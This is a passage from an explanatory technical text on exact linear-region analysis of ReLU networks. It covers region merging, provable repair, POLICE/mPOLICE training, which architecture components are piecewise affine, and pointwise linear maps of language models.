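| Boston house prices | Squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |
| Home loans | AUC | 0.832 | 0.839 | 3 |

Merging made predictions worse on the two strongly curved problems and slightly better on the credit and loan data. The loan network had two layers of five neurons each and 62 occupied regions. After merging, one group contained about 85% of the loans, one consisted mostly of defaults, and one mostly of loans that didn't default.

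The merged model no longer equals the network, so it can't explain the network's decisions exactly. The scores in the table measure how well it predicts the data, not how often it agrees with the network. For the credit data, the merged model was often a single logistic regression, which is a good reason to use logistic regression instead of the network. The loan model is harder to interpret than three linear formulas alone would be, because it still uses the original network to assign each loan to a group.

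Sattelberg and colleagues tested a similar idea on digit classifiers. They grouped the local maps separately for each of the ten outputs and replaced each map with the average of its group. With ten groups per output, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 92.3% in a network with one hidden layer. In two much larger image classifiers, it fell from 99.1% to 96.6% (Inception-v3) and from 98.9% to 81.7% (ResNet-152).

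These results suggest that many of the local maps are redundant. But the method has to run the original network on each image to find its local map and choose the nearest group average. That choice may already contain much of the network's decision. With only one group per output, which removes the choice, Inception-v3's accuracy was 9.7%, about the same as guessing.

Another response is to train the network to have larger regions around the data, as the maximum margin regulariser does. The weight constraint in OpenBox's experiments also reduced the number of occupied regions. Neither method guarantees a large region around every input.

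We can also explain a group of regions together while keeping each region's own map, an approach Black and colleagues (2022) call the "polytope lens". A group has no single affine map, but some exact statements may still hold across it. In the example network's regions 1010, 1110 and 1111, the weight of x₂ is 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so raising x₂ raises the output as long as the input stays in these regions. The weight of x₁ is 1, 0 and −3, so raising x₁ can raise the output, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the region.

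Sudjianto and colleagues use the same reasoning when they plot the weights from many regions together. In the loan network, a higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, as lenders would expect. But the plots cover only occupied regions, so they can't prove that this holds for every possible applicant.

### Provable repair

An explanation may reveal that a network makes a decision for the wrong reason, but correcting the network is difficult because changing a weight alters both the affine map within a region and the region's boundaries. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate these effects by making two copies of the network. The *activation channel* keeps the original weights and determines the masks. The *value channel* computes the output with those masks, whatever the signs of its own preactivations. At first the copies are identical,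 so together they compute the original function.

Suppose we change the second layer's weights by Δ and its biases by δ, but only in the value channel. If h is the output of the first layer, the network's output changes by

W₃D₂(Δh + δ).

The masks stay the same, so this change is linear in Δ and δ. Requirements on the output at a list of inputs then become linear inequalities, and a linear program can find the smallest Δ and δ that satisfy them, whereas repairing a single layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard. The method repairs one layer at a time because changing two at once would multiply the unknowns together.

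For example, the example network outputs −3 at (5, 2). Suppose the output there should be at least 1, while the output at (3, 2) stays at 1. The first layer outputs (6, 3) at (5, 2) and (4, 1) at (3, 2), and g₂ is on only at (5, 2). Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the changes to the two weights and bias of g₁, and q₁, q₂ and q₀ the changes for g₂. The requirements are

−3 + 6p₁ + 3p₂ + p₀ − 6q₁ − 3q₂ − q₀ ≥ 1,

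1 + 4p₁ + p₂ + p₀ = 1.

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is q₁ = −2/3, with the rest zero. It reduces the weight from h₁ to g₂ from 1 to 1/3.

The repaired network may no longer be continuous. Along the line x₂ = 2, g₂ still switches on at x₁ = 11/3, but its value there is now −28/9 instead of 0. The output jumps from 1 to about 4.1, then falls to 1 at (5, 2). The same change in an ordinary network would move the switching point to x₁ = 5 but leave the output continuous.

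Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the method to infinite sets of inputs. If the output must satisfy a linear condition for every input in a polytope, the method divides the polytope along the network's regions and imposes the condition at the corners of each piece. This is enough because the repaired network is affine on each piece. Where several pieces share a corner, the method imposes the condition there once with each piece's masks, because the repaired network's output may jump between pieces.

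On the segment from (3, 2) to (5, 2), the two pieces meet at (11/3, 2). After the repair, the outputs at the ends of the first piece are 1 and 1, and those at the ends of the second are about 4.1 and 1, so the output is at least 1 on the whole segment. Repairing a whole polytope requires a piecewise linear network, but repairs at individual points also work with activation functions such as tanh, because the value channel can use the function's tangent at the activation channel's preactivation.

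Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their methods with fine-tuning, which continues training on the inputs that the network gets wrong. One test network, an image classifier called SqueezeNet with 727,626 parameters, was 93.6% accurate on ImageNet photographs but only 18% accurate on a set of unusually difficult ones. Another classified 96.5% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 20% when artificial fog was added. Repairing this second network along the line from a clear image to its foggy version covers every amount of fog in between. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the repairs also helped on similar inputs without losing much of what the networks had learned.

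These two benefits were observed in experiments and are not guaranteed. The proof covers only the inputs in the specification, and "smallest" refers to the change in the weights, not the change in the network's behaviour elsewhere. If the linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen layer of the value channel can meet the requirements. The repaired network also takes more computation to run, because the two channels differ from the repaired layer onward.

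### Affine behaviour by design

POLICE, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2023, trains a network to be affine on one chosen convex region, rather than repairing it after training. Because activation regions are convex, the network is affine on the whole region if each neuron's preactivation has the same sign at every corner.

POLICE adjusts the biases until no neuron's preactivation changes sign between the region's corners. For example, the preactivation x − 1 goes from −0.2 to 2 on the interval from 0.8 to 3. Raising the bias by 0.2 changes these values to 0 and 2.2, so the neuron no longer switches inside the interval. Once the whole network is affine on the region, a linear condition on its output needs checking only at the corners, as in provable repair.

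*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) extends the method to several regions. The inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex set, so if two separate reghave the same pattern, the network is affine on both and on everything between them. mPOLICE therefore gives each region a different pattern. Adjusting only the biases may not be enough. For example, a neuron with preactivation wx + b and a positive w can't be on for x from 0 to 1 and off for x from 2 to 3, since this would require both b ≥ 0 and b ≤ −3w. Changing the weight as well makes this possible, for instance with w = −1 and b = 1.5.

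During training, mPOLICE repeatedly takes these steps:

1. For each neuron and region, choose on or off according to the sign at the majority of the region's corners.
2. If two regions have the same pattern, change one of them in a few neurons.
3. Layer by layer, find the smallest change to the weights and biases that gives every corner the chosen signs.

Step 3 is a convex optimisation problem, but it may have no solution for some choices of signs. For example, no neuron that takes x directly as input can be on for x from 0 to 1, off from 2 to 3, and on again from 4 to 5. The paper proves that the network is affine on a region if the signs match there, but it doesn't prove that the procedure can always produce matching signs.

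In one experiment, a network learned the sine function, except that its output had to be constant on one interval and at most −0.5 on another. mPOLICE reduced the measured violation of these conditions from 0.026 to 0.0008, but the mean squared error outside the two intervals rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. The method makes the network exactly affine on each interval, but it imposes the output conditions through a penalty in the training loss, so they hold only up to a tolerance.

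In the sine experiment, the constrained phase took 14 of the 61 seconds of training. Ataei and colleagues report 5–25% extra training time for their classification and regression examples, which had two inputs. Unlike a network with separate activation and value channels, the finished network takes no extra computation to run. But the time for each adjustment rose quickly with width and depth in tests with up to eight layers and 64 neurons per layer. The number of corners is a more serious limit for problems with many inputs, since a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, far too many to process one by one.

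## Does the decomposition hold for the architectures in use today?

Masking works for any network whose components are all continuous and piecewise affine. Nearly all components of an ordinary convolutional image classifier meet this condition, but the main components of a current language model do not.

| Component | What it computes | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | The same few weights at every position | Affine | It is a matrix with repeated entries |
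| Average pooling | The mean of each small window | Affine | The weights are fixed fractions |
| Residual connection | z + F(z) | Affine wherever F is | It only adds |
| Batch normalisation, frozen | γ(z − μ)/σ + β | Affine | μ and σ are constants |
| Leaky ReLU | One slope above zero, another below | Piecewise affine | Each sign has its own slope |
| Max pooling | The largest value in each window | Piecewise affine | It copies one of its inputs |
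| GELU, SiLU | z times a smooth factor | Curved | The slope changes continuously |
| Gated units | A product of two functions of the input | Curved | Products of affine functions are quadratic |
| Layer normalisation | The input divided by its own spread | Curved | The divisor depends on the input |
| Softmax attention | An average whose weights depend on the input | Curved | It multiplies functions of the input |

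### Layers that only change the matrices

As Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues note in *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), a convolution is multiplication by a structured matrix. For example, sliding the weights (2, −1) along three inputs gives the matrix with rows (2, −1, 0) and (0, 2, −1). Average pooling over windows of four is also multiplication by a matrix, and each row of that matrix has four entries of ¼ and zeros elsewhere.

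A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Where the block computes Vz + a, the sum is (I + V)z + a, with I the identity matrix. The shortcut contains no switches, so it adds no inequalities, but it changes the rows of the neurons that come after it.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each preactivation, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by γ and adds β. With μ = 2, σ = 4, γ = 8 and β = 1, it turns z into 2z − 3, and we can absorb this into the weights and bias of the layer before it. During training, however, μ and σ are computed from the current batch, so they depend on the inputs and the layer is no longer affine. Wei and colleagues therefore analyse batch normalisation only with the fixed constants of a trained network.

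### Masks for leaky ReLU and max pooling

A leaky ReLU only replaces the zeros in the mask with a small slope. Wei and colleagues allow any two slopes, a for positive preactivations and b for the rest, so the diagonal entries are

Dᵢᵢ = a if zᵢ > 0, and Dᵢᵢ = b otherwise.

If the example network used slopes of 1 and 0.1, its local map at (1, 3) would be 0.78x₁ + 1.02x₂ − 2.1 instead of x₁ + x₂ − 3.

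For max pooling, the activation pattern must also record which input wins in each window. The mask is a *selection matrix* P, with one row per window and a single 1 in the winner's column. If the pooling comes before the ReLU, the recursion becomes

Vₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖPₖVₖ,

aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖPₖaₖ + bₖ₊₁,

where Dₖ now has one entry per window. Suppose that neuron i wins, with row vᵢ and constant αᵢ. Each other neuron j in the window adds the inequality

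(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x + αᵢ − αⱼ ≥ 0.

Max pooling over h₁ and h₂ in the example network would select h₁ at (3, 2), where the preactivations are 4 and 1. It would still select h₁ as long as x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ x₁ − x₂, which simplifies to x₂ ≥ ½.

Croce and colleagues' robustness bounds also cover networks with max pooling. For these networks, the distance dB must account for the hyperplanes where a different input to a pool becomes the largest, as well as those where a neuron switches on or off. At (3, 2), the two preactivations differ by 3 and their rows differ by (0, 2), so the largest input changes at an l2 distance of 3/2.

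Max pooling before or after the ReLU gives the same output, because the ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. But the order of the two operations affects how many pieces we have to track. For a window of four, pooling first gives up to 8 combinations of which preactivation is largest and whether the ReLU is on. Applying the ReLU first gives up to 33, because the pattern also includes whether each of the other neurons is on. In both cases the output on each piece is either one of the four preactivations or zero, so there are only five different affine functions of the preactivations.

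### Why smooth activations, normalisation and attention break it

The GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both are almost straight far from zero. At z = 10, the SiLU returns 9.9995. But neither graph contains a straight segment, so a fixed mask would not be exact on any region. A verifier can still get valid bounds by enclosing the curve between straight lines.

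A gated unit multiplies two functions of the same input. SwiGLU, for instance, computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices and ⊗ is coordinate-wise multiplication. Replacing Swish with a ReLU would still leave the product. With a single input and both weights equal to 1, the unit would compute ReLU(x) · x, which is x² for positive x and therefore not affine there.

Layer normalisation and its simpler variant, RMSNorm, divide a list of numbers by a measure of its size. If we ignore the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero, multiplying the list x by a positive number doesn't change the result of RMSNorm. An affine function Ax + c can have this property throughout a region only if A is zero, which would make it constant there. But when x has two or more entries, the result of RMSNorm changes with the direction of x, so RMSNorm isn't affine on any region.

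Attention lets a language model combine information from different *tokens*, the words or parts of words that make up its text. A list of numbers, the *embedding*, represents each token. From each embedding the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplication with weight matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Take two tokens with the one-number embeddings x and 0, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The first token's output is

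(e^(x·x) · x + e^(x·0) · 0) / (e^(x·x) + e^(x·0)) = x/(1 + e^(−x²)).

At x = 0, 1 and 2, this equals 0, 0.73 and 1.96, so equal steps in x give unequal steps in the output. No neuron appears in the formula, and using ReLUs elsewhere in the model would not change it. Removing the softmax would not make the layer piecewise affine either, because the layer would then multiply a query, a key and a value that all depend on x, which gives x³.

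### Linear maps of language models at a single input

For one given text, we can still write a language model's calculation as a linear map. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses the fact that each operation has the form A(x)x. The method computes the factor A at the actual input x\* and then holds it constant:

- Swish(x) becomes sigmoid(x\*) · x.
- Normalisation becomes x/√var(x\*).
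- Attention keeps the weights it had at x\* and applies them to the values, which are linear in x.

Composing all the layers gives one matrix per token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's output embedding, from which it predicts the next token. The sum needs no offset because the linear layers have no biases, as in many open-weight language models. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Golden computes the matrices by setting PyTorch to treat the frozen factors as constants during automatic differentiation, and calls the result the *detached Jacobian*.

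Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and reported a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. An appendix adds Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek R1 model. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and reported errors around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit.

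These maps differ from the local affine map of a ReLU network in two ways. First, they are generally not the true Jacobian. At x = 1, the frozen version of Swish is 0.731x, which has slope 0.731, while Swish's derivative is 0.928. Second, they are exact only at the input where we froze the factors. At x = 1.1, the frozen map is off by 0.021, while the tangent line is off by only 0.0015. Despite the earlier title, Golden describes the maps as "pointwise" linear and acknowledges that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away.

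Golden also shows that the ordinary Jacobian times the input doesn't reproduce a language model's output, but this comparison leaves out the tangent's offset, f(x\*) − Jx\*. With the offset, the tangent is also exact at x\*. In a ReLU network without biases, the offset is zero in every region, so the Jacobian times the input equals the output. Mohan and colleagues used this property in 2019 to interpret image-denoising networks, and Golden's method extends it to other components.

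The tiny reconstruction error confirms the algebra and the code, but it is weak evidence about how the model works, because infinitely many matrices map any given nonzero input to any given output. The choice of what to freeze can also change which input the output is attributed to. For example, the gated unit Swish(x₁) · x₂ outputs 1.46 at (1, 2). Freezing the Swish factor gives 0.73x₂, and freezing x₂ along with Swish's sigmoid gives 1.46x₁. Both are exact at (1, 2), but the first attributes the whole output to x₂ and the second to x₁. For Llama's gated units, Golden freezes the Swish factor.

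Golden also reports that most of each matrix's effect comes from a few directions. Over 100 short phrases, the average *stable rank* of the first token's matrix was 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, where 1 means that a single direction accounts for everything. Some of these directions correspond to sensible words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most" and "first" on the output side. Others had no clear relation to the text, and the early layers gave unintelligible words.

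Low rank alone is weak evidence, because some rank-1 matrix can always map a single input to its output. Testing the matrix on other texts is more informative. Golden took the matrix that an intermediate layer produced for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of unrelated sentences. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix carries some of the phrase's meaning, but Golden presents these as pilot results, with one example from each of three models.

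Golden argues that validity in a neighbourhood matters less for language models because real inputs are always token embeddings, never the points between them. That is a fair reason not to worry about small continuous changes. But changing one word also requires a new set of matrices, so the method can't certify that a model behaves the same way on a whole set of texts. In a ReLU network, this is possible for the inputs in a linear region because the same affine map applies to all of them.

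### Activation patterns during training

Some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use ReLUs in their *feed-forward blocks*, the small fully connected networks between attention layers. Pérez-Corral and colleagues included seven such models in a study of how activation patterns change during training. They hypothesize that the patterns settle early and that training then mainly adjusts the affine maps.

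They first prove that, for almost all weights and almost all inputs, a sufficiently small change to the weights leaves the input's activation pattern unchanged. This holds because preactivations vary continuously with the weights, just as they do with the input.

The proposition gives no lower bound on how large a "sufficiently small" change can be, and the limit depends on the input. If we change only the bias of h₂ in the example network, the pattern at (3, 2) stays the same under any change smaller than 1. At (3.6, 2), where the preactivation of g₂ is −0.2, an increase of just over 0.1 switches g₂ on. The proposition applies to the first steps of training as well as the last, so it can't show that patterns settle before weights do. The researchers say that it doesn't imply convergence, and they leave the hypothesis to experiments.

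After each training batch, they measured the average change in the weights and the fraction of mask entries that flipped on a fixed set of validation examples. They smoothed both curves, rescaled each to its own range, and divided the average of the weight curve by the average of the pattern curve. A ratio above 1 means pattern changes were more concentrated in one part of training than weight changes, usually the beginning.

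| Networks | Model–dataset pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 1.12 to 3.6 |
| Transformers for text | 4 | 1.7 to 12 |
| Transformers for images | 3 | 7.2 to 11 |

The average ratio is 3.85 and the median is about 2.7. The ratio compares heights, not times, and the paper warns against reading it as a stabilisation time, although the abstract describes the result as pattern changes decaying three times earlier. Plain fully connected networks showed little or no gap.

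The choice of optimiser may explain part of the gap in transformers. GPT-2 has the highest ratio, 12, and its weight curve stayed at 97% of its range on average, so its updates hardly shrank. The researchers trained all seven transformers without lowering the learning rate over time, and used AdamW, which rescales gradients to keep the steps roughly the same size. The optimiser can't be the whole explanation, since two convolutional networks trained with ordinary gradient descent also had ratios above 3. Few flips from one batch to the next don't prove that a pattern has settled, because small changes can accumulate over thousands of batches.

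For the transformers, the study tracked only the feed-forward blocks. Even if every ReLU in those blocks stayed either on or off, the whole model would still not be affine because of its attention layers.

### How far exact region analysis reaches in 2026

Golden lists the activation functions of three open-weight model families: SwiGLU in Llama 3, an approximate GELU in Gemma 3 and Swish in Qwen 3. None of these functions is piecewise affine. Pérez-Corral and colleagues call smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU the default in standard transformers, and switched to ReLUs where necessary for their own experiments. The three families date from 2024 and 2025, so they may not represent the newest models. But softmax attention and layer normalisation would each rule out an exact decomposition, whatever the activation function.

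Exact region analysis therefore applies to ReLU controllers, to most convolutional classifiers up to their raw scores, and to single ReLU feed-forward blocks inside a transformer. Such a block has flat-sided regions in the space of its own inputs, but those inputs have already passed through normalisation and usually attention, so the corresponding regions of token embeddings generally have curved borders. A network's size does not determine whether the analysis applies. The large image classifier VGGNet16 has an exact affine map on each region, while the two-token attention layer above, with one number per token, has none.
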